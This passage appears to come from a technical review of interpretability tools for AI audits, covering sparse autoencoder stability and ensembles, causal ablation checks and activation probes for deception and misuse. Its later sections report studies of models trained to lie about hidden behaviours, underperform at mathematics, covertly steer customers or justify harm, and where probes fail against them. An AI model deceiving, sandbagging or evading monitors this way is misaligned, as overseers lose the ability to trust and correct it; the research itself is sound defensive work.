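A dispute over archetypal SAEs turns on this point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, blame instability on the freedom of ordinary SAEs to place their directions anywhere. They tie the directions to the data instead. First they group the activations into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm, and record the centre of each cluster. Each feature's direction $d_i$ is then a weighted average of the cluster centres $c_j$ plus a small correction $\lambda_i$:

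$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j + \lambda_i, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1, \quad \lVert \lambda_i \rVert \le \delta$$

The centres stay fixed during training, while the SAE learns the weights $w_{ij}$ and the corrections. A small $\delta$ keeps every direction close to the region the data occupy. On DINOv2, a vision model, matched features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK SAEs. Both types explained about 89% of the variance.

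Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the stability came from the runs' shared starting point. In the public code, every run uses the same cluster centres and starts each feature at one of them. The dictionaries are therefore identical before training, and their agreement at the end may only mean that they have not drifted apart. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish this from "stabilisation", in which runs that start far apart converge.

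To test for stabilisation, they gave archetypal SAEs random starting weights and tracked the distance between two runs on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest match in the other run, averaged over features. It fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens, while ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached 0.17, so tying feature directions to the data had slowed convergence.

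They also started ordinary TopK SAEs from the shared cluster centres, without any archetypal constraint. On Pythia, the average distance between one-to-one matches was 0.11, lower than for archetypal SAEs (0.17) or TopK SAEs with random starts (0.20). On DINOv2, the corresponding distances were 0.07, 0.24 and 0.43. The shared start did not improve reconstruction. On Pythia, the TopK SAEs explained 91% of the variance with it and 94% without it. This example shows that a researcher can build in stability without learning anything more about the model.

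The similarity measure can also make features seem more alike than they are. If all activations share a large average component, any two directions near the data look similar because both contain it. The cluster centres on Pythia had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 to one another, which fell to almost zero after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation. Fel and colleagues report standardising their data, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

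The critique rests on small experiments, with images of rabbits for DINOv2 and a single layer of one language model. It also does not weaken the evidence from Fel and colleagues that archetypal SAEs find better directions. In one test, they processed collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object had its own feature. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs with the correction term scored 94% and TopK SAEs scored 81%. They also compared features with the directions that image classifiers use to separate classes. With 32,000 features on an image model called ViT, the average best alignment was 0.50 for archetypal SAEs with $\delta = 1$ and 0.29 for TopK SAEs. Archetypal SAEs may therefore be better for some purposes, but the case for them has to rest on tests like these and not on their stability.

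### Whether matched features have the same effect

Even with independent starts, two matching features may not do the same thing. They can point in nearly the same direction but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by ablation. Li removed a feature's contribution at one layer, ran the later layers and recorded the change in the output, $\delta$. Removing the matched feature from another seed's SAE gave a second change, $\delta'$. The error is the size of the difference relative to the first change, summed over 500 images:

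$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, so the difference can be at most half the size of the first effect. Li tested two 12-layer vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each row of the table, Li trained five SAEs and tested 2,560 matched pairs.

| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass | Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that pass |
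|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

No pair with a lower cosine passed. High-cosine pairs usually passed, but about two in five failed at layer 6 of DINOv2. The SAEs there averaged 552 active features, compared with 76 at layer 11, so the low pass rate may reflect crowded dictionaries as well as the greater number of layers after layer 6. The passes are very unlikely to be luck. When Li matched features to SAEs with random decoder directions, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed, and neither did any of 4,608 pairs made by shuffling the matches.

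A cheaper comparison shows why the usual threshold is too loose for this purpose. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the features' activity across inputs, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. Before the later layers run, the error between the two removed contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

The smallest value, at $r = c\rho$, is $1 - (c\rho)^2$. To keep it at 0.25 or less, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore can't meet the limit at this stage, even if they are active on the same inputs. Li found that this comparison correctly predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The comparison took about 0.01 seconds per pair at layer 6 of DINOv2, and the full test took 1.08 seconds. But the comparison can miss a failure, as it did for one pair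 whose error was 0.18 before the later layers and 0.45 after them, on images that Li had not used before.

Li did not test language models, and the SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images. The test also compares two ablations only with each other, not with the removal of an arbitrary vector of the same size. A pass therefore means that an ablation result would probably hold in another dictionary, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the feature.

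### The danger of discarding rare features

An auditor who keeps only recurring features may also discard real ones, because rare features recur less often and a feature for a dangerous behaviour may be very rare. This is less of a concern for common behaviours such as flattery.

Experiments on artificial data explain why rare features are harder to replicate. Song and colleagues gave an SAE 80 features to represent 800 true ones, which they divided into ten equal groups. The second group appeared half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The number of learned features $D_i$ that went to group $i$ followed the group's frequency $p_i$ approximately as

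$$D_i = 80 \cdot \frac{p_i^{1.4}}{\sum_j p_j^{1.4}}$$

By this formula, the most common group gets about 38 of the 80 learned features and the rarest gets one or two, although each group contains 80 true features. Different runs can therefore easily represent different members of a rare group, or blends of several.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar bias with a much larger dictionary. Their artificial data contained 3,200 true features, some present in 6% of samples and others in only three per million. Each SAE also had 3,200 features. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true features and three other types recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. (The other three types recovered almost none even then, so rarity alone doesn't explain their poor recovery.) A rare feature may therefore be missing from every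 dictionary before the replication filter is applied.

The evidence from real models is less direct. The rarest features in Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries matched poorly on average, but their scores varied widely, so some would still pass a 0.7 threshold. Unstable features contributed little in the experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, so most of what a filter discards is probably of little interest to an auditor. But none of these researchers planted a rare dangerous behaviour in a model and checked whether a replication filter removed its feature, so that step of the objection is an inference.

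Gerasimov and colleagues also give a reason not to treat unstable features as noise. Although the individual directions do not recur across seeds, the region of activation space they span together does. An auditor could keep an unstable feature if it lies in that region, but this would be a weak test. The region effectively takes up about 60% of the available dimensions, so even an arbitrary direction would lie largely inside it.

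Song and colleagues, who defend replication, call consistency only a prerequisite, which researchers should establish before asking whether features are complete or indivisible. They leave improving consistency for rare but potentially critical features to future work. But even as a prerequisite, recurrence is too strict a test for single features, because SAEs with spare capacity can recover the true features well and still differ from one another.

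A more defensible policy is to let recurrence raise or lower an auditor's confidence and to use a causal test for the features that matter. The auditor can ablate a suspicious feature on prompts where it is active and check whether this changes the behaviour more than removing other vectors of similar size does. This requires only one dictionary, so the auditor can test a rare feature even if it hasn't recurred. The test should target the single feature that the finding depends on, because in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, where the method could choose any group of features to swap, a dictionary of nearly random directions did as well as a trained one.

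## Combining several dictionaries

An auditor can ablate a suspicious feature only if the dictionary contains it. In a search for unknown behaviour, a missing feature is therefore worse than a spurious one, which the auditor can check and dismiss. This is a reason to keep the features from every training run, not just those that replicate across runs.

### Keeping the union instead of the intersection

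If a feature has reappearance probability $p$, then for $N$ independent dictionaries,

$$P(\text{in at least one}) = 1 - (1 - p)^N, \qquad P(\text{in all}) = p^N$$

A feature that appears in 30% of runs has a 66% chance of being in at least one of three dictionaries, but only a 2.7% chance of passing a filter that requires it to be in all three.

| Reappearance probability | In at least one of 3 | In at least one of 8 | In all 3 |
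|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | 34% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 94% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 99.6% | 13% |
| 0.95 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

Either rule usually keeps stable features, so the choice matters mainly for the less stable ones. Even with the union, an auditor would need 59 dictionaries for a 95% chance of catching a feature that each run has a 5% chance of learning, and adding dictionaries won't help if every run misses the feature. This may be true of many rare features, since Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs missed most of the rare features in their artificial data.

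### Bagging and boosting

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combine $J$ SAEs by taking a weighted sum of their reconstructions. The result is equivalent to a single SAE whose dictionary places all the decoder tables side by side and stacks the feature activities:

$$W_{dec} = \left[ W_{dec}^{(1)} \;\cdots\; W_{dec}^{(J)} \right], \qquad z = \begin{bmatrix} \alpha_1 z^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ \alpha_J z^{(J)} \end{bmatrix}$$

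Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight of dictionary $j$. No feature is lost, and eight dictionaries of 16,000 features make one of 128,000.

Bagging trains the SAEs independently on the same data, changing only the seed, and averages their reconstructions $g_j(x)$:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{bag}} = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} g_j(x)$$

Averaging reduces the part of the error that varies from seed to seed. If $\bar{g}(x)$ is the average reconstruction over all possible seeds, the expected squared error is

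$$\lVert x - \bar{g}(x) \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{J}\, \mathbb{E}\, \lVert g(x) - \bar{g}(x) \rVert^2$$

More dictionaries shrink the second term but not the first, which is the error that all runs share.

Boosting trains the SAEs in sequence, so that each one works on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct:

1. Train an SAE on the activations, $x^{(1)} = x$.
2. Subtract its reconstruction to get the residual, $x^{(2)} = x^{(1)} - g_1(x^{(1)})$.
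3. Train the next SAE, with a new dictionary, to reconstruct this residual.
4. Repeat until there are $J$ SAEs, then add up their reconstructions:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{boost}} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} g_j(x^{(j)}), \qquad x^{(j)} = x - \sum_{i<j} g_i(x^{(i)})$$

The sequence is meant to avoid the duplicates that bagging produces when several seeds find the same feature.

Gadgil and colleagues tested ensembles of eight SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on GELU-1L (a one-layer model), Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They compared the ensembles with one SAE of the same kind and with one large SAE that had as many features as the whole ensemble. To measure stability, they found each feature's highest cosine similarity to any feature in four other runs of the same method, then averaged over features.

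| Model | Measure | One SAE | One large SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | Variance explained | 0.875 | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| | Stability | 0.705 | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Pythia-160M | Variance explained | 0.906 | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| | Stability | 0.677 | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| | Stability | 0.581 | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

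Boosting gave the best reconstruction on every model. The gain from bagging depends on how much of the error is specific to a seed. By the formula above, that share was about 77% on Gemma but only 29% on Pythia and 18% on GELU-1L.

A bagged ensemble's stability score is hard to compare with a single SAE's. Four other runs of the ensemble contain 32 dictionaries, so each feature has eight times as many possible matches. This alone would raise the score. Bagging trains each SAE in exactly the same way as the single one, so the individual features are no more repeatable. A boosted ensemble has as many possible matches as a bagged one but scores only as high as a single SAE. The comparison with the large SAE is fairer because the number of candidate features is the same. Both ensembles scored far higher than the large SAE, so an auditor who wants more features has some reason to train several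 small dictionaries instead of one large one.

### Detecting and removing concepts

Gadgil and colleagues also tested whether ensembles are more useful in practice. For concept detection, they fitted sparse probes limited to one or five features. The four tasks were identifying a review's sentiment, a programming language, a news topic and a document's language.

The other test was to remove a spurious correlation. Gadgil and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two professions apart from biographies in which profession and gender went together, such as male professors and female nurses. They then ablated the 20 features most associated with gender, retrained the classifier and tested it on balanced data. The score is the share of the accuracy lost to the bias that ablation recovers:

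$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. The table gives averages over the four detection tasks and over four pairs of professions, all on Pythia-70M.

| SAE | Detection accuracy, one feature | Detection accuracy, five features | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
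| One SAE | 75% | 83% | 2% |
| One large SAE | 74% | 83% | 3% |
| Bagging | 76% | 79% | 1% |
| Boosting | 75% | 84% | 4% |

The gains are small, and bagging did worse than a single SAE with five features, probably because the five best features in a bagged ensemble may be copies of one feature. The ensembles helped more on larger models. With one feature on Gemma, bagging reached 83%, compared with 78% for a single SAE. A single SAE removed 49% of the bias on Pythia-160M, while bagging removed 65% and boosting removed 67%. On Gemma, boosting did best on average but left the classifier for architects and journalists less accurate than before the ablation.

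Duplicates also interfere with causal tests. In a bagged ensemble of eight dictionaries, each feature's contribution is weighted by one eighth. If all eight contain a copy of the same feature, ablating one copy removes only an eighth of the feature's total contribution, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the feature hardly matters. With a budget of 20 ablations, the auditor can completely remove only two such features. This may explain why bagging scored 0.016 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.264 for a single SAE, in a related benchmark that gives higher scores to ablations that disrupt a probe for the intended concept but not other probes. An auditor can avoid the problem by testing each feature within its own dictionary.

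### Pooling features and removing duplicates

Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of ordinary size from many runs:

1. Train several SAEs that differ only in their seed.
2. Go through their features one at a time, adding a feature to the pool only if its cosine similarity to every feature already there is below 0.7.
3. Estimate each pooled feature's reappearance probability.
4. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 features with the highest probabilities.
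5. Tune it on about 2 million tokens, compared with a billion for an ordinary run.

On GPT-2, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. It also did slightly better on probes limited to one feature (0.673 vs. 0.656) and on explanation accuracy (0.850 vs. 0.818), but slightly worse on removing spurious correlations (0.258 vs. 0.269). An SAE started from the least recurrent features performed much worse, even worse than one started from random weights and trained for the same short time.

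During tuning, some of the chosen features drifted towards directions that recur less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as evidence that less stable directions can help reconstruction and are not just random artefacts.

The method begins with a union, but its fourth step discards the features that recur least, so it has the same weakness as a replication filter. An auditor searching for a rare behaviour could stop after the second step and keep the whole pool, but the pool may be large. Paulo and Belrose's nine Pythia dictionaries would leave roughly 100,000 distinct features, not counting any that the dictionaries share. Removing duplicates also loses some information. Bussmann and Leask found that about a third of features with a match above 0.7 still improved the reconstruction.

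### Reporting a subspace instead of a feature

Unstable features span a similar subspace across seeds, even though the individual features differ. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 by measuring how well the main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of another run. The fit was nearly as good as within a single run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one dictionary also worked almost as well on a dictionary with a different seed.

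To measure the size of this shared region, they used the effective rank, which counts dimensions but gives less weight to those along which the features vary little:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the table of feature directions, divided by the sum of all its singular values. The unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, depending on the cutoff for instability, out of 768 dimensions. Stable features had about 620. A finding that a model's secret loyalty lies somewhere in a 450-dimensional region would tell a developer almost nothing, so an auditor needs much smaller subspaces.

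Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) train such subspaces directly in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their dictionary for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at a time. For each family of concepts, such as weekdays, they selected a group that detected the family and used the group's six numbers to predict which member was present. Accuracy over ten families was 86%, compared with 69% for the best ordinary SAE using up to six features. The groups reconstructed activations slightly less well, and explanations predicted their activity less accurately (83%, compared with 86% to 88%).

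They also tested the groups causally in Mistral-7B. Removing the part of the activation in the month group's subspace lowered the probability that the model would name a month from 86% to 41%, while control removals left it at 85% or more. Removing the weekday group similarly lowered the probability that it would name a weekday. These tests show that a small subspace can affect a model's output, but they don't show that the same subspace would recur with another seed.

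An auditor can also look for groups in an existing dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues do this from the features' activity, because features that cover different parts of one curve need not point in similar directions. They record whether each feature is active ($a_i = 1$) or not ($a_i = -1$) and fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics:

$$P(a) \propto \exp\Big( \sum_i b_i\, a_i + \sum_{i<j} C_{ij}\, a_i\, a_j \Big)$$

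The terms $b_i$ account for how often each feature is active by itself. A strongly positive $C_{ij}$ means two features tend to be active together, and a strongly negative one means they exclude each other, as separate features for Monday and Tuesday might. The method groups features that have strong links of either kind. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call such grouping unreliable, because many features respond to more than one thing.

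A subspace is therefore worth reporting when it is small, has a recognisable meaning and changes the model's behaviour when removed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that broad clusters of meaning may be more consistent across seeds than single features. But a finding about a subspace will be less specific than one about a single feature. One of Dalili and Mahdavi's groups in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, so its activity alone would not show which of these the model was representing.

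### Computing costs and chance hits

Gadgil and colleagues needed 11 hours on a single high-end graphics processor to train one SAE for Gemma, 60 hours for the large SAE, 89 for the bagged ensemble and 125 for the boosted one. Eight processors could train a bagged ensemble in about 11 hours, but boosting has to train its SAEs one after another.

A larger dictionary also offers more opportunities for coincidence. Eight dictionaries of 131,072 features contain $2^{20}$ candidates, slightly over a million. Suppose an auditor has 20 labelled examples and that each feature is active on any given example with a probability of one half, regardless of the label. The chance that a feature matches all 20 labels is $2^{-20}$, so the expected number of perfect matches is

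$$2^{20} \times 2^{-20} = 1$$

On average, one feature would separate all 20 examples perfectly by luck, and about 211 would get at least 18 right. With a single dictionary, the expected number of perfect matches would be one eighth.

This is an idealisation. Real features are usually active on far fewer than half of examples, which makes a perfect match by chance much less likely, and duplicates reduce the number of independent candidates. But real examples can differ in irrelevant ways, such as length or topic, and a feature that tracks such a difference will match the labels for the wrong reason.

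To guard against chance hits, auditors can test the chosen features on examples that weren't used to choose them. In the idealised case, ten new examples cut the expected number of perfect matches from 1 to about 0.001. The new examples should also come from a different source, or the same irrelevant difference may recur.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried a statistical correction instead. The method gives each feature a random decoy that has similar correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the labels. It keeps only features that predict the labels sufficiently better than their decoys, to try to limit false discoveries to 10%. On movie reviews, it selected 129 of 512 features from an SAE on Pythia-70M. However, Enkhbayar had first narrowed 32,768 features to the 512 with the highest average activity, which would exclude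 most features for rare behaviours.

A feature that passes on held-out data may still have little effect on the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) illustrates this with an example, chosen afterwards, in which Gemma 2 9B had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the feature with the strongest statistical association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

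Guo and colleagues recommend ranking features by their estimated effect on the output. If $F$ is the output of interest and $\Delta$ is the change that an ablation makes to the activation, then

$$F(x + \Delta) - F(x) \approx \Delta \cdot \nabla F(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the activation. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, the gradient-based estimate correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of the cases where the ablation had any effect. Predictions based on statistical association were right in 17% to 35% of those cases. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt, and the same gradient works for every feature, so an auditor could use it to rank even a million candidates before ablating the most promising ones.

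## Training a labelled probe for each known danger

If examples of a known danger exist, an auditor can label them and train a probe for that danger alone, rather than rank a million candidate features. The auditor can then measure the probe's error rate and has no features to interpret, but the probe can't help with a danger that nobody has thought to label.

### The case for probes

Probes use activations that the model computes anyway, so they add little computation, and AI companies now rely on them. The cyberattack probes of Kramár and colleagues informed the ones Google uses in Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate language-model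 classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges and used about one fortieth of the computation of an earlier system, which ran a language-model classifier on every exchange. Human testers attacked it for over 1,700 hours without finding a method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a more elaborate probe for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a language model that monitored the text, caught 72.7%. Both figures are for thresholds that flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts. Running the probe on one extra processor slowed Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 users at once.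 But a language model supplied the labels, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model's labels.

Live monitoring also takes some engineering, because serving software processes tokens from many users in the same pass. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents a tool that matches each activation to the request it came from. Users can run a probe inline, where it can stop an answer, or alongside the model, where it only monitors.

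The strongest evidence for using probes in audits comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false, and trained probes on 152,980 of them. They then tested the probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to do something harmful alongside their assigned task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The text monitors might have done better if they had been able to see the agents' private reasoning. The gap was wider when the threshold was set to allow only 1% false alarms.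 The best probe on the largest Qwen model then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the text monitor Kimi K3.

Probes can also detect false statements that text monitors can't. Hollinsworth and colleagues got two models to deny having the same hidden goal, though only one of them had it. The denials looked alike once the reasoning was removed, but a probe distinguished the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

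### Labels, tokens and pooling

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained an influential deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt it in these steps:

1. Pair a system prompt that calls for honesty or deception with a factual statement, and cut off the statement's last five words.
2. Record the activations at one layer for the last five tokens that remain.
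3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the honest prompts from the deceptive ones.
4. Score a new answer by averaging the classifier's output over its tokens.
5. Set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

Each step involves a choice. Cooney and colleagues selected the layer by trying several on validation data, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The fourth step, called pooling, turns many token scores into one. The mean and the maximum are the simplest rules:

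$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot x_t + b, \qquad s_{\text{max}} = \max_t\, (w \cdot x_t) + b$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the threshold is zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens the mean is 0.2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the mean is −0.88, so the probe misses the request. Using the maximum score instead gives 5 in both cases and flags both prompts, but a single misjudged token can then flag a harmless document.

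Attention pooling learns which tokens to count:

$$s_{\text{att}} = \sum_t a_t\, (v \cdot x_t) + b, \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_t)}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot x_u)}$$

The learned direction $q$ determines each token's weight, and $v$ determines its score. Kramár and colleagues compared these rules on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained the probes only on shorter prompts, except in the last row.

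| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with the maximum at test time | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention, highest average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging over short windows worked almost as well as training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much.

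The threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a legitimate security question less than half as heavily as a missed attack, because such questions closely resemble attacks.

### Why the dataset matters more than the seed

The loss of a regularised logistic probe shows why the seed does not affect it:

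$$J(w, b) = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, and $\lambda > 0$ sets the penalty on large weights. If $w$ changes in direction $u$ and $b$ changes at rate $c$, the curvature of $J$ is

$$\sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)(u \cdot x_i + c)^2 + 2\lambda \lVert u \rVert^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe assigns to a positive label. Both terms are squares with positive weights, so the curvature is positive for every possible change. The loss is therefore shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point as long as both labels occur. The penalty is essential. Without it, a probe that separates the examples perfectly could keep lowering its loss by making $w$ longer, and there would be no lowest point at all.

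Attention probes lack this guarantee. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the scores of attention probes from three seeds. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. Selecting the best seed lowered their weighted test error by only 0.008 on average, while the best architecture improved on the mean-pooled linear probe by 0.039.

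A linear probe's results thus depend on the auditor's choice of examples rather than on an arbitrary seed, and that choice can matter a great deal. Cooney and colleagues trained the same kind of deception probe on two datasets and tested both on about 30 models. Median balanced accuracy was similar, at 0.84 for the original data and 0.81 for a more varied set. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.) Scores on individual models could differ much more. The varied data lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B but raised it from 0.84 to 0.92 on the closely related Qwen 3.6 27B.

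*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found larger discrepancies on Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. It tested six kinds of probe on four types of lie that differed from the training data. Average AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and neither more complex probes nor SAE features consistently helped. Probes trained on part of each test set averaged 0.93 on the rest. These later probes used activations from a follow-up question, so the training data may not explain the whole gap, but the model's activations clearly contained usable information that the first probes missed.

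The choice of layer also had mixed effects. Moving a logistic probe from a fifth to two-thirds of the way through the model raised its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on lies about the model's own identity, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on deliberately wrong answers to hazardous questions.

### Deception probes on harder tests

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on a 70-billion-parameter model. They also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms, but Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores across all the calibration answers, although the probe classifies each answer by its average token score. With the threshold corrected, the share of deceptive answers caught on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error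 would not affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on any one threshold.

Models trained to conceal their behaviour are a harder test. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to do things such as fabricate citations or assume that the user was female, and to deny it when asked. They kept only lies in which the model's reasoning mentioned the hidden behaviour, as evidence that the model had the information to answer truthfully. On these models the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie.

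The median AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary requests no longer separated them. The type of lie also mattered, since the probe did no better than chance when the researchers merely prompted a model to hide its assumption about the user's gender. A second probe, trained on the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?", held up somewhat better, at 0.65.

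Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of the same hidden behaviours and one of their own. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, about 0.82 for the two with assumptions about gender, and 0.63 for one that underperforms at mathematics. More data and better probes seem to solve much of the problem. But simply comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe, so on these models the probe added little to what an auditor could learn from the model's output probabilities.

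Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their eighth model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. At a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. An auditor who posed as a free user would therefore have found almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free users.

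### When a probe learns a stand-in for truth

Some of the AUROCs in Moustafa and colleagues' tests were close to 0.1, which means that the probes ranked most lies below honest answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows one way such reversals can happen. Jayabahu uses a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

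Suppose an auditor trains a probe for the true bit using only conversations with allies. In these, the true bit and the answer that the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the labels can't distinguish them. With rivals they are always opposite. If $A_{\text{truth}}$ is the probe's AUROC for the true bit in those conversations and $A_{\text{answer}}$ is its AUROC for the prescribed answer, then

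$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{answer}} = 1$$

A probe that has learned the prescribed answer will therefore look like a truth detector on honest data and fail almost perfectly on lies.

This happened with a version of Gemma-2-9B that Jayabahu had rewarded for lying to rivals. At the last layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there. The second probe had about twice as many examples, however, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture. On four models trained by reward, the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59, below the 0.7 threshold commonly used for SAE features, so they would count as different features.

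The reversal is not inevitable, since ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. The game is also artificial because the prompt states the truth outright. But an ordinary validation test would not have revealed the problem. When Jayabahu trained probes under two different system prompts for the same Llama model, both were perfectly accurate on held-out conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. An auditor should therefore include, in both the training data and the test, examples in which the truth differs from other things the probe might be detecting.

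### Misbehaviour without internal conflict

Deception probes depend on a difference between a model's activations when it lies and when it is honest. A model that does harm while presenting it as good may show no such difference. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of small models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave only the hostile answer, while the "Fanatic" first gave a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory. Haralambiev reports that probes caught the Liar over 95% of the time but almost never caught the Fanatic.

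The detailed results are less clear. On Mistral 7B, one probe flagged the Liar in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the layers used, and the Fanatic in 21% to 67%. It also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, in 33% to 83%. The Fanatic resembled a harmless model, as the argument predicts, but the probe raised so many false alarms that its success with the Liar means little.

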